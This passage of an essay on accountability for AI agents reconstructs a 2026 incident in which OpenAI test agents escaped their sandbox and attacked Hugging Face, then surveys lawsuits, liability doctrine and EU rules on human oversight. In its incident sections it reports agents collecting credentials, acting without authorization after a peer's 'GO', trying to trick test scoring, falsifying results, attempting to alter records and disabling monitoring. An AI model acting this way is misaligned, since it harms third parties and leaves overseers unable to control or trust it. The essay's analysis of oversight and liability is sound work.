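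Even so, someone at OpenAI could have stopped the tests on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Some staff had seen the message board by then, but according to OpenAI, its significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents. The people with the authority to stop the tests lacked the understanding they needed, although they had time to acquire it.

### Whether the model went rogue

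DeBardeleben argues that saying the model "went rogue" misplaces accountability. People at OpenAI gave the agents a hacking task, made them less likely to refuse it, and relied on isolation that failed. In his view, the agents just kept pursuing their assigned goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, similarly told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

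OpenAI's own findings support much of this reading. The company had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It then tested the model on 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI later found in experiments that using ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

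There was a sensible reason to leave out some of these safeguards, because a test can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to do it. But a test without them needs closer monitoring. OpenAI already had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but didn't run it on these tests. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

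DeBardeleben is less convincing when he says the agents didn't abandon their objective. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. One agent noted in its written reasoning that an action would be unauthorized, but went ahead without any person's authorization after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to METR and Redwood, agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it. OpenAI reported that none of this improved the agents' scores.

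More than half of the agents using the message board joined the attack. Others refused, so a better-behaved model might have prevented it, but a tendency to refuse doesn't block an action the way an enforced boundary does.

OpenAI is accountable for the incident on either reading, because it both trained the model and ran the sandbox. The word "rogue" matters mainly because it suggests that nobody could have foreseen the incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it had tested the sandbox and that the agents used previously unknown flaws.

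A company can be unaware of a particular flaw and still know that its agents might find one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. OpenAI staff noticed unauthorized internet access in May, and on 5 July the company discovered that agents had taken over an internal service in late June. After that, it is hard to argue that this kind of harm was unforeseeable.

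### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and neither organization took payment. Three researchers worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted.

Under an agreement with OpenAI, the outside report covered only the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The report therefore describes in detail what the agents did that week, but not why staff let the tests continue on 27 June or who decided to resume them on 7 July. The public depends on OpenAI's account for those decisions. OpenAI's summary mentions teams and leaders, but doesn't identify who approved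 running the tests with reduced safeguards.

By contrast, the NTSB investigated Uber's staffing and one-second pause as well as what the car's software did. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong wanted AI companies to give a neutral body the access the NTSB has, and suggested that the law might have to require it for serious incidents. The defense and security publication War on the Rocks gives OpenAI some credit for disclosing the incident and giving outsiders access. But it objects that the scrutiny began only after the company had detected and framed the problem, and that disclosure afterwards doesn't settle whether development should have gone ahead.

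### Pauses and new rules at OpenAI

OpenAI paused one kind of training for its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. The company said the work had been expensive and had delayed its research.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond, and who can stop a test or approve restarting it. Knight Capital similarly had no procedure for disconnecting its router. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This improves on June because the activity now stops if staff remain unsure.

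British nuclear regulators also use a figure of 30 minutes, but in their case automatic equipment makes the plant safe while people work out what has happened. At OpenAI, the agents may keep running during the half hour, and at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack they would carry out about 150 more actions. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully automatic shutdown.

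An automatic shutdown depends on monitoring that the agents can't disable. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If an agent can do that, its monitor doesn't meet the definition of an enforced boundary.

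### California's lawsuit

Official inquiries began within weeks. On 4 August, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to keep everything relating to the intrusion. California served an investigative subpoena in October and filed its lawsuit in San Francisco on 16 November.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and allowing its agents to access other organizations' systems without authorization. The second is that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning it affected a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

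The complaint puts the number of times that agents escaped OpenAI's control in testing at more than 80. The company itself reported these cases to the state, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities named in the complaint, the penalties would total $400,000, though a court could count violations quite differently. The state's demands that OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct probably matter more than the penalties.

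OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with the attorney general. The complaint about fairness has some merit, but a whole industry can be careless, and a danger is easier to foresee when it is widely known.

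As of mid-November, no court had ruled on either claim. The case is harder to judge than those against Knight or Citigroup, where regulators could point to rules that required a firm to control its orders. California is relying on general laws about business practices and public nuisances, so the court may have to decide after the event what isolation and monitoring would have been adequate. A ruling could give other companies a clearer standard, though a settlement might not.

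### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and told the Australian government in September, and the matter came before parliament in October. California's complaint also mentions the incident and alleges that the models accessed non-public data.

At least two months passed before the government heard about it. Evidence can be deleted during a delay that long. For example, if a portal keeps its access records for 60 days and an agent enters on 15 June, the records would be gone by mid-August. A government that learned of the access in September would have to rely on whatever the company had kept.

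The company's records may also be unreliable. METR and Redwood found that more than 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately falsified, though the falsifications they saw were easy to spot. Agents had also tried to alter the records. METR and Redwood found no successful changes to the original transcripts from that week, but because of the attempts, investigators need a copy that the agents can't access.

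Hugging Face was in a better position than the Australian government because it detected the intrusion itself, within days. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, it learned that the company had already revoked some of them, which helped connect the two investigations. The two organizations had separate records and could check each other's accounts. If neither had been looking, the attack might have remained unexplained.

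Accountability afterwards also depends on whether the company is willing to report what it finds and whether anyone has the power to demand an explanation. A parliament can question its own ministers and officials about how they protected a portal, but it has less power to question the people who chose the model's safeguards, because they work for a company in San Francisco.

### Developers, deployers and users

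Three parties could be liable when an agent causes harm: the developer who builds the model, the deployer who puts the agent to work, and the user who gives it a task. In July 2026, OpenAI was all three. Amazon also made the coding agent and employed the engineers who used it. Such cases are relatively simple because the company can't blame a customer or a supplier for the agent's design or use.

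An AI agent can't be liable under current US law. It can't pay damages or appear in court, and Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* expects judges to apply existing legal doctrines to the people and companies around it. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* describes a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who note that the law already attributes intentions to corporations, which have no minds. They think courts could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without treating the agent as a person, and people would still bear the liability. Courts would consider factors such as how far the agent departed from its instructions and how persistently it pursued a goal despite obstacles.

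One possible basis for liability is agency law, which deals with people acting for others. Suppose a hotel lets an AI agent give refunds of up to $200, and the agent promises a guest $900. If the guest reasonably believed that the agent was allowed to offer that much, the hotel may have to pay it. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Software suppliers may also be liable. A federal court in California allowed a discrimination claim against Workday to proceed on the theory that its software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent.

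These doctrines suit customers better than they would suit Hugging Face, which never dealt with OpenAI's agents as representatives of the company. A victim in that position would more likely have to prove negligence by showing that the company owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused a legally recognized injury. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports on a discussion in Washington where Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." The panelists also warned that criminal liability is harder to establish, since it usually depends on a person's state of mind.

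A California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, but a victim still has to prove the rest of the case. In October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would go further, the AI Agent Accountability Act. Under it, companies that build or run agents could face civil and criminal liability for hacking by those agents, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

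The law firm also found that one of the largest AI companies has updated its terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term can shift the cost between the company and its customer, but it doesn't normally take away the rights of injured people who never signed the contract. It also makes customers responsible for risks they may not be able to judge. An essay in Lawfare argues that users should bear more responsibility the better they can understand an agent's dangers, and that developers should tell them its limitations. A small business that buys an agent has little chance of finding out how the model behaves when given an impossible task.

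### Where the law is unsettled

Lawyers disagree about how much the law needs to change. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarizes work by Maarten Herbosch, who thinks tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted refinements. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) sees essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

One open question is whether companies should face strict liability, which would make them pay for harm their agents cause even if they had been careful. Victims wouldn't have to find out what happened inside the company, which would help someone in the Australian government's position. Blycha and colleagues, who propose a legal registry for agents, worry that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless they had a practical way to manage and insure the risk. The Washington panel discussed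 compulsory insurance modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law that provides compensation for nuclear accidents. But insurers would have little history on which to base their prices, and agents that run on the same model could all fail at once.

The law is least clear when agents from several developers work together. Srinivasan (2026) outlines three ways to divide liability. Suppose three companies' agents jointly cause a loss of $900,000, and a court assigns the companies 60%, 30% and 10% of the fault. If each company pays in proportion to its fault, the first owes the victim $540,000, which the victim loses if that company is bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $900,000 from any of the companies, even the one with 10% of the fault, which can then try to recover the others' shares. A court could also presume that the developer of the agent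 coordinating the rest is mainly responsible, unless that developer proves otherwise.

All three rules require proof of which agent did what and who ran it. Srinivasan therefore wants companies to record every handoff between agents and to make each agent traceable to its developer. Without those records, a victim might know that one of three companies caused the loss but be unable to prove a case against any of them.

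*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by Artzt and deVadoss, proposes that an organization take on legal duties when it chooses to let an agent act without review. The organization would have to define the agent's authority in advance and agree with any other companies involved on who is responsible for what. It would still have to require human review above clear thresholds, by someone with the information, authority and time to stop the action before it did harm.

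## Laws that still require a human overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to oversee certain AI systems that help run power grids, water supplies and roads, however fast those systems act. Cybersecurity agencies in seven countries have given infrastructure companies similar advice. The law and the advice both conflict with the argument for giving up supervision, though less than they seem to.

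Neither the agencies' advice nor the EU's requirements were binding in late 2026. The advice is voluntary, and the EU has postponed its requirements, which were due to apply from August 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that they will now start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) dates the final approval of the delay to 29 June 2026, about five weeks before the original deadline. Systems already on the market when the requirements start will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Grid equipment can stay in service for decades, so this exemption could last a long time.

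### Which systems count as high-risk

The oversight requirements apply only to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Point 2 of its Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, explains that these systems are classified as high-risk because a failure could endanger many people and disrupt ordinary life.

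The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this narrowly. A safety component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, and it counts only if a member state has officially identified the company using it as critical. Two grid companies could therefore run identical software and only one would need an overseer. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities will probably follow them.

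The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists software that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic and AI pressure sensors in drinking-water systems as examples of high-risk AI. It excludes software that forecasts electricity demand and AI used solely for cybersecurity, even though a program that isolates a hacked computer may act faster than anyone can check. AI safety components in nuclear energy production also fall outside this category because other law covers them.

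Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but software that detects a coming outage and warns the control center is not, partly because operators decide how to respond. A supplier could describe much the same product either way. So a system can fall outside the category that requires human oversight partly because it relies on a human operator.

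An enforced boundary might also keep an AI controller from counting as a safety component. The Commission wants anyone classifying a system to consider whether an independent backup could prevent the harm. Relays that would disconnect a transformer before the controller could damage it might be such a backup. This comes close to accepting the argument for boundaries. But a test based on physical damage could miss a controller whose main danger is a blackout. In Spain in 2025, relays protected a great deal of equipment while the whole country lost power.

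### What the overseer must be able to do

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the text as of July 2026, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The supplier must enable the overseer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
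- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

The supplier can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for its customer to carry out, or do both.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the customer, which the Act calls the deployer, to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The software consultancy INNOQ's *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* adds that deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and notify the supplier of risks.

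These qualifications resemble the authority and capacity that Romanchuk and Bondar require of a reviewer. A company that gave the job to an untrained employee, or to one whose managers ignored every objection, would break the law. The list doesn't mention time, though. A lawyer could argue that "support" includes enough time to think, and a regulator might agree, but a company could also assign a well-trained engineer with full authority to a system too fast for anyone to follow.

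### A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds

Suppose a grid company uses a learned controller, classed as high-risk, to keep the voltage within safe limits. Every 20 milliseconds, about one cycle of Europe's alternating current, the controller sets how much reactive power a large battery absorbs. That makes 50 actions a second and 4.3 million a day, so six months of logs would contain nearly 800 million actions.

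| Ability under Article 14 | With this controller |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Possible, by studying test results beforehand and watching trends on a screen |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Possible through training, though the overseer isn't judging single outputs |
| Interpret the output | Possible for a summary of many actions, or for single actions afterwards |
| Decline to use, override or reverse | The overseer can leave the controller off or reverse its overall effect, but can't override an action before it happens |
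| Stop in a safe state | Possible for later actions, if engineers have prepared a safe state |

People can still exercise most of these abilities when designing, monitoring or shutting down a system. But interpreting or overriding an individual output requires someone to judge it in time, and nobody can do that in 20 milliseconds.

Whether this satisfies Article 14 depends on how courts read it. The overseer must be able to override the output "in any particular situation", which could mean each action or a period such as a stormy afternoon. The second reading seems better, because Article 14 explicitly requires people to check each decision for some systems, but not for infrastructure. When AI identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border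 control. Article 14 also requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

On that reading, the law would require someone to watch the controller and be able to switch it off, but not to supervise its individual decisions. But if the overseer needs ten seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the controller will have acted another 500 times. It would have acted 1,600 times during the 32-second cascade in Spain, and an overseer who needed a minute to respond would have been too late.

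Limiting how fast the controller can change the battery's output could give the overseer more time. Suppose the battery can absorb up to 200 units of reactive power, and the controller, changing this by one unit per action, can go from zero to the maximum in four seconds. If a separate device limited the change to 20 units a minute, a mistaken rise to the maximum would take ten minutes. But the controller would also be too slow to help with a sudden rise in voltage, which may be what the company bought it to do.

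Pressing the stop button may itself cause trouble, because the battery would no longer be holding the voltage down. A safe state might instead mean holding the last setting or handing over to a conventional controller. Engineers have to choose and test the safe state beforehand, so even the overseer's ability to intervene in an emergency depends on their decision.

AI agents raise a different problem, because a person might have time to read one step but not to follow a long chain of them. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, concluding that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behavior drifts in ways nobody can trace. They also report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance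 specifically on agents, and a technical standard covering human oversight was still a working draft.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate, and agencies in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as a dam's gates or a water plant's pumps.

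The agencies first ask whether a company needs AI at all or could use an established technology instead. They advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can grow before operators notice them. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

One fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. It can read data from the plant but can't change anything, and maintenance staff have weeks to judge its recommendations. A human overseer suits this system because the work is slow enough for a person to do well.

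For AI that does control equipment, the agencies recommend safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They advise companies to decide in advance when poor performance will return the system to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise logging the AI's actions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from an employee's. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant for the AI to analyze, without giving it continuous access to the plant's network. Several of these measures are boundaries, so the guidance combines boundaries with supervision, as Singapore's framework does.

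The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," but they don't specify which humans. They recommend that companies define the roles of everyone involved, including developers, suppliers and users, partly to avoid confusion about liability after an incident. Without defined roles, an investigator couldn't tell from the agencies' statement whether to question the operator on shift, the engineer who set the threshold or the manager who bought the system.

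A strict reading of the advice would rule out some useful fast AI. But a company could follow it by giving millisecond decisions to simple conventional controls and using AI only where people have minutes or days to respond. The European panel's proposal to automate shunt reactors fits this approach. It gives up any advantage a learned controller might have, but engineers can explain the result.

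### Whether overseers catch errors

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies on how governments use algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable because officials can point to a person who is supposed to catch the mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that their proposed oversight works.

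Later experiments support his doubts, at least in medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Both groups diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, but one group's advice contained deliberate errors on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the other group. Since only half the cases came with faulty advice, the effect on those cases was probably larger.

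All these doctors had taken a 20-hour course in using AI, which included checking its output. So the training about automation bias that Article 14 implies doesn't reliably stop people from being misled. The study was small and used written cases instead of real patients, but the doctors had about 75 minutes for six cases, far longer than most overseers of fast systems would get.

Experience helps human overseers catch automated systems' errors, but even experienced overseers can miss more than half of them. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%.

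Adding a person can sometimes help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination tended to do better where the people were more accurate than the AI on their own. This suggests that a company should give overseers the decisions they are good at, which for a grid might include whether to run a controller during an unusual storm.

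People may also lose the skills they need to take over, which would make any plan to revert to manual control less reliable. The cybersecurity agencies warn of this loss of skill, and a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centers offers some evidence of it. After doctors there began using AI to find growths called adenomas, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so something else may have contributed to the drop.

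None of these studies involved power grids or waterworks, where operators see different information and often train on simulators. A company could test its own overseers by inserting known faults into a simulation. If they caught 35 of 50 in time, the company would know that roughly three in ten were getting through, and could add a boundary for the kinds they missed. Nuclear operators already have to justify the time they allow for manual actions, but it isn't clear what a company must prove under the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that effective oversight is still hard to define and that tests for it will be complex.

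### Liability sponges and rubber stamps

A company may find human overseers useful as people to blame, even if they often can't catch errors. Legal scholars call such an overseer a "liability sponge" because they absorb legal responsibility that would otherwise fall on the company or its supplier. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a closely related idea.

Suppose the voltage controller causes a blackout in 30 seconds. The operator on duty has that long to notice a fault among 1,500 actions and decide that stopping the controller would be safer than leaving it on. If the operator doesn't press the button, the company's records will show that a trained person was on duty, had the authority to stop the controller and didn't. On paper, the company has done what Article 26 requires and the operator has failed.

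The AI Act gives individual operators some protection from blame, because its duties fall on providers and deployers. An operator could argue that the company never gave them the support that oversight requires. But the Act doesn't stop prosecutors from charging an individual under national criminal law, much as Arizona prosecutors charged the operator after the crash in Tempe.

Companies could reduce the problem by recording in advance what they expect of the overseer. If the record gave the operator ten minutes to respond to a voltage alarm, nobody could fairly blame the operator for a failure that took 30 seconds. Whoever decided that ten minutes was enough would have to explain why.

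A human overseer may also act without adding any judgment, by rubber-stamping the automated decision. European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Regulators have long held that token human involvement doesn't avoid this restriction. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic.

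Few cases are that clear. As with the permission requests from Anthropic's coding agent, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped checking. And the data protection rule concerns decisions about people, so it rarely applies to a voltage setting or a valve.

For infrastructure, the main legal test will be whether people can oversee the system "effectively", as Article 14 requires. An IAPP article on preparing for the Act criticizes companies' tendency to offer an organizational chart as proof of oversight. A chart shows who has authority, but evidence that those people sometimes disagreed with the system, and that the company acted on their objections, would be much more convincing.

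### Why keep an overseer

The best argument for human oversight is that people notice problems no limit covers. OpenAI staff saw agents using an improvised message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Citigroup's trader eventually recognized the mistaken sale and cancelled the remaining orders, which had passed every hard limit. Neither responded quickly enough to prevent all the harm, but a company with no one watching would probably have responded even later.

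An overseer can also refuse. An engineer who thinks a controller is unsafe can decline to switch it on, whereas a limit on the controller allows any action within that limit. The power to refuse matters most before a system starts and when someone wants to restart it after a fault, and there is usually time to think in both cases. It is of little use if the engineer would be fired for using it, so Article 26's requirement for authority and support is more important than the stop button.

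*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes a broader idea called meaningful human control, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. It combines understanding a system, being able to intervene and being able to trace responsibility to a person. Liu and Xu accept that autonomous systems can outpace human reactions, and say that clear accountability doesn't require constant operational control. But they also want AI to be only a support tool in high-risk operations, with people making the final decision. People can't do that for grid actions that take 20 milliseconds. The grid could still be under meaningful human control if someone understood the controller well enough to choose its limits and had the power to withdraw it.

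Oversight can also give people affected by a system someone to complain to. If a factory's machines stop whenever the voltage dips, its managers may know about a problem that never appears on the grid company's screens. Only a person can listen to them and reconsider the setting.

The AI Act does little to secure this benefit for infrastructure. People affected by many high-risk systems can ask the deployer to explain a decision, but the Act excludes critical infrastructure from that right. Public bodies and some companies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe how people will oversee it. According to Taylor Wessing, systems used in specified critical infrastructure are exempt from this requirement too. The factory's owner could still write to the grid company or its regulator, but the Act wouldn't oblige the overseer to answer.

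## Do boundaries only move accountability elsewhere?

Critics of enforced boundaries say that somebody still chooses the limits, and that this person may be no easier to question than the machine. The objection has at least five versions:

1. Accountability moves up to the people who set the boundaries, and outsiders can't identify them.
2. So many people contribute to the limits that none of them answers for the result.
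3. Blame falls on the operators left beside the system, who have little control over it.
4. People harmed by an action that stayed within its limits have no broken rule to point to.
5. Choosing a limit means choosing how much harm is acceptable, and the public can't challenge that choice.

Supporters can reply that boundaries are meant to move accountability to people with time to deliberate. This is a good reply if accountability reaches those people. Their time to deliberate matters little if a company can't say which of them chose a numerical limit.

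### Finding the person who set the limit

*The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), by former investment bank analyst Dan Davies, describes one way to lose track of the person accountable for a decision. Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement, such as a rule book or a computer system, that separates a decision from anyone responsible for it. People affected by the decision can't reach whoever made it, so the decision-maker doesn't hear about mistakes.

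Suppose a bank's software freezes a customer's account because a payment went over a limit. The clerk who answers the phone can't lift the freeze and doesn't know who chose the limit. The customer gives up, and whoever chose the limit never learns that the software froze an innocent person's account.

Hard limits can easily become accountability sinks, because they work by stopping the people nearby from overriding them. But the clerk could pass the complaint to a named person who reviews the limit every month. The freeze would stay in place for now, but the reviewer could change the limit next month.

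Calling a system "autonomous" can also hide who made the choices behind it. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that engineers use the word for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can adopt its own moral principles. Current AI systems are autonomous only in the engineers' sense. When a company blames an accident on "autonomous behavior", it seems to have explained the accident without identifying anyone responsible. But if an agent deletes a company's live systems, people gave it permission to delete them, designed its training and approved its use.

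Medsker and Virmani are right that investigators should look for these choices, but finding one doesn't show that the person who made it could have expected the harm. An engineer may have granted a permission for a good reason, years before anyone connected an AI agent to the system.

### Thirteen trades and one programmer

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal traced a fast automatic decision back to the person behind it. The case concerned 13 trades in April 2017 on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran. Quoine was also the exchange's main market maker, a firm that continually offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. By its own estimate, it did about 98% of the market-making there, using a program that took prices from other exchanges.

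On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in this program. The program stopped receiving outside prices, and the exchange's list of orders shrank.

B2C2, another market maker, also traded automatically. Its software normally worked out a price from the 20 best orders on the list. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written most of the software, had given it a fallback price in case the list was nearly empty. The software would then offer to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin.

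Two of the exchange's customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually used the orders on the list to estimate whether borrowers could repay. On 19 April, with few orders left, it treated both as likely to default and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would have fetched about 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

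Nobody had decided to pay 10 bitcoin for an ether. As with the power line and the data centers, different people's choices had combined badly, this time along with an oversight. Boonen had chosen the fallback price, Quoine's designers had chosen how to close out risky loans, and somebody had missed a step after changing the passwords.

Quoine's main defense was unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can undo a contract if one side was mistaken about something fundamental and the other side knew it. Programs don't know anything, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and they chose the programmer's. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and whether he had acted to take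 advantage of this. The trial court had considered what Boonen knew when he wrote the software, but the appeal court extended the period up to the moment of each contract.

The trial court accepted that the customers honestly believed the exchange had safeguards against such trades, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley. According to a summary by Asia Law Network, the appeal court considered this a mistake about how the exchange worked, which wasn't enough to undo the contracts. The appeal court also found that Boonen hadn't known of any mistake. He had testified that the software needed some price to work from even when the list was empty.

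Quoine also had no right to cancel under its own terms, which described a filled order as "irreversible". It was therefore liable for breach of contract, though the judges rejected a separate claim for breach of trust. The majority, four judges including Singapore's chief justice (Fountain Court, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020), thought the traditional law of mistake could handle contracts made by programs (RPC, *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial*).

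The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. Any such trader would have realized at once that something had gone badly wrong, so Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades. His approach seems fairer in this case, though the majority's gives traders more confidence that a completed trade will stand.

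The case is encouraging for supporters of boundaries because Boonen had to explain in court why he had chosen the number 10, and the company that had let its exchange accept absurd prices bore the loss.

### When nobody wrote the rule

B2C2's software was deterministic, so it always gave the same output for the same input. The judges said this mattered to their reasoning because such a program does only what it was programmed to do. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses the harder case of AI systems that are not deterministic and act without human involvement.

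Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a model on past trades, and the model had learned to quote a price of 10 bitcoin whenever few orders were left. Nothing Boonen knew when he wrote the training code would explain that price. The appeal court's longer period would help the other side undo a trade if his staff had seen the model quote absurd prices in tests and left it running. But a company that never tested its model would know less, so its trades would be harder to undo, and the law would reward companies for not testing.

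Mance's question about a reasonable trader avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the programmer knew. Regulators could also ask why anyone let the model quote prices without a limit, since somebody made that decision even if nobody chose the price.

### Responsibility gaps

People are usually responsible for an outcome only if they could control and foresee it. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a learning machine may be unable to do either, because they can't predict what it will do. There may then be nobody who can fairly be held responsible, which he called a responsibility gap.

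Others have divided the gap or denied that it matters, as Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, recount before offering a mathematical theory of their own. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps. A boundary helps with some of them more than others:

| Gap | What is missing | What a boundary can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Little, if the boundary-setter was careful |
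| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to the people it affected | The setter can explain the limit, though often not the action |
| Public accountability | An official or organization that can explain itself to the public | Helps if a court or regulator can question the setter |
| Active responsibility | People who recognize a duty to prevent harm | Gives a named person that duty beforehand |

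A boundary can partly restore the control and knowledge that Matthias thought were missing. A manager who caps an AI agent's spending at $5,000 can't predict what it will buy, but does know the most it can lose. The cap limits only financial loss, though, so the agent might still buy something dangerous for $50.

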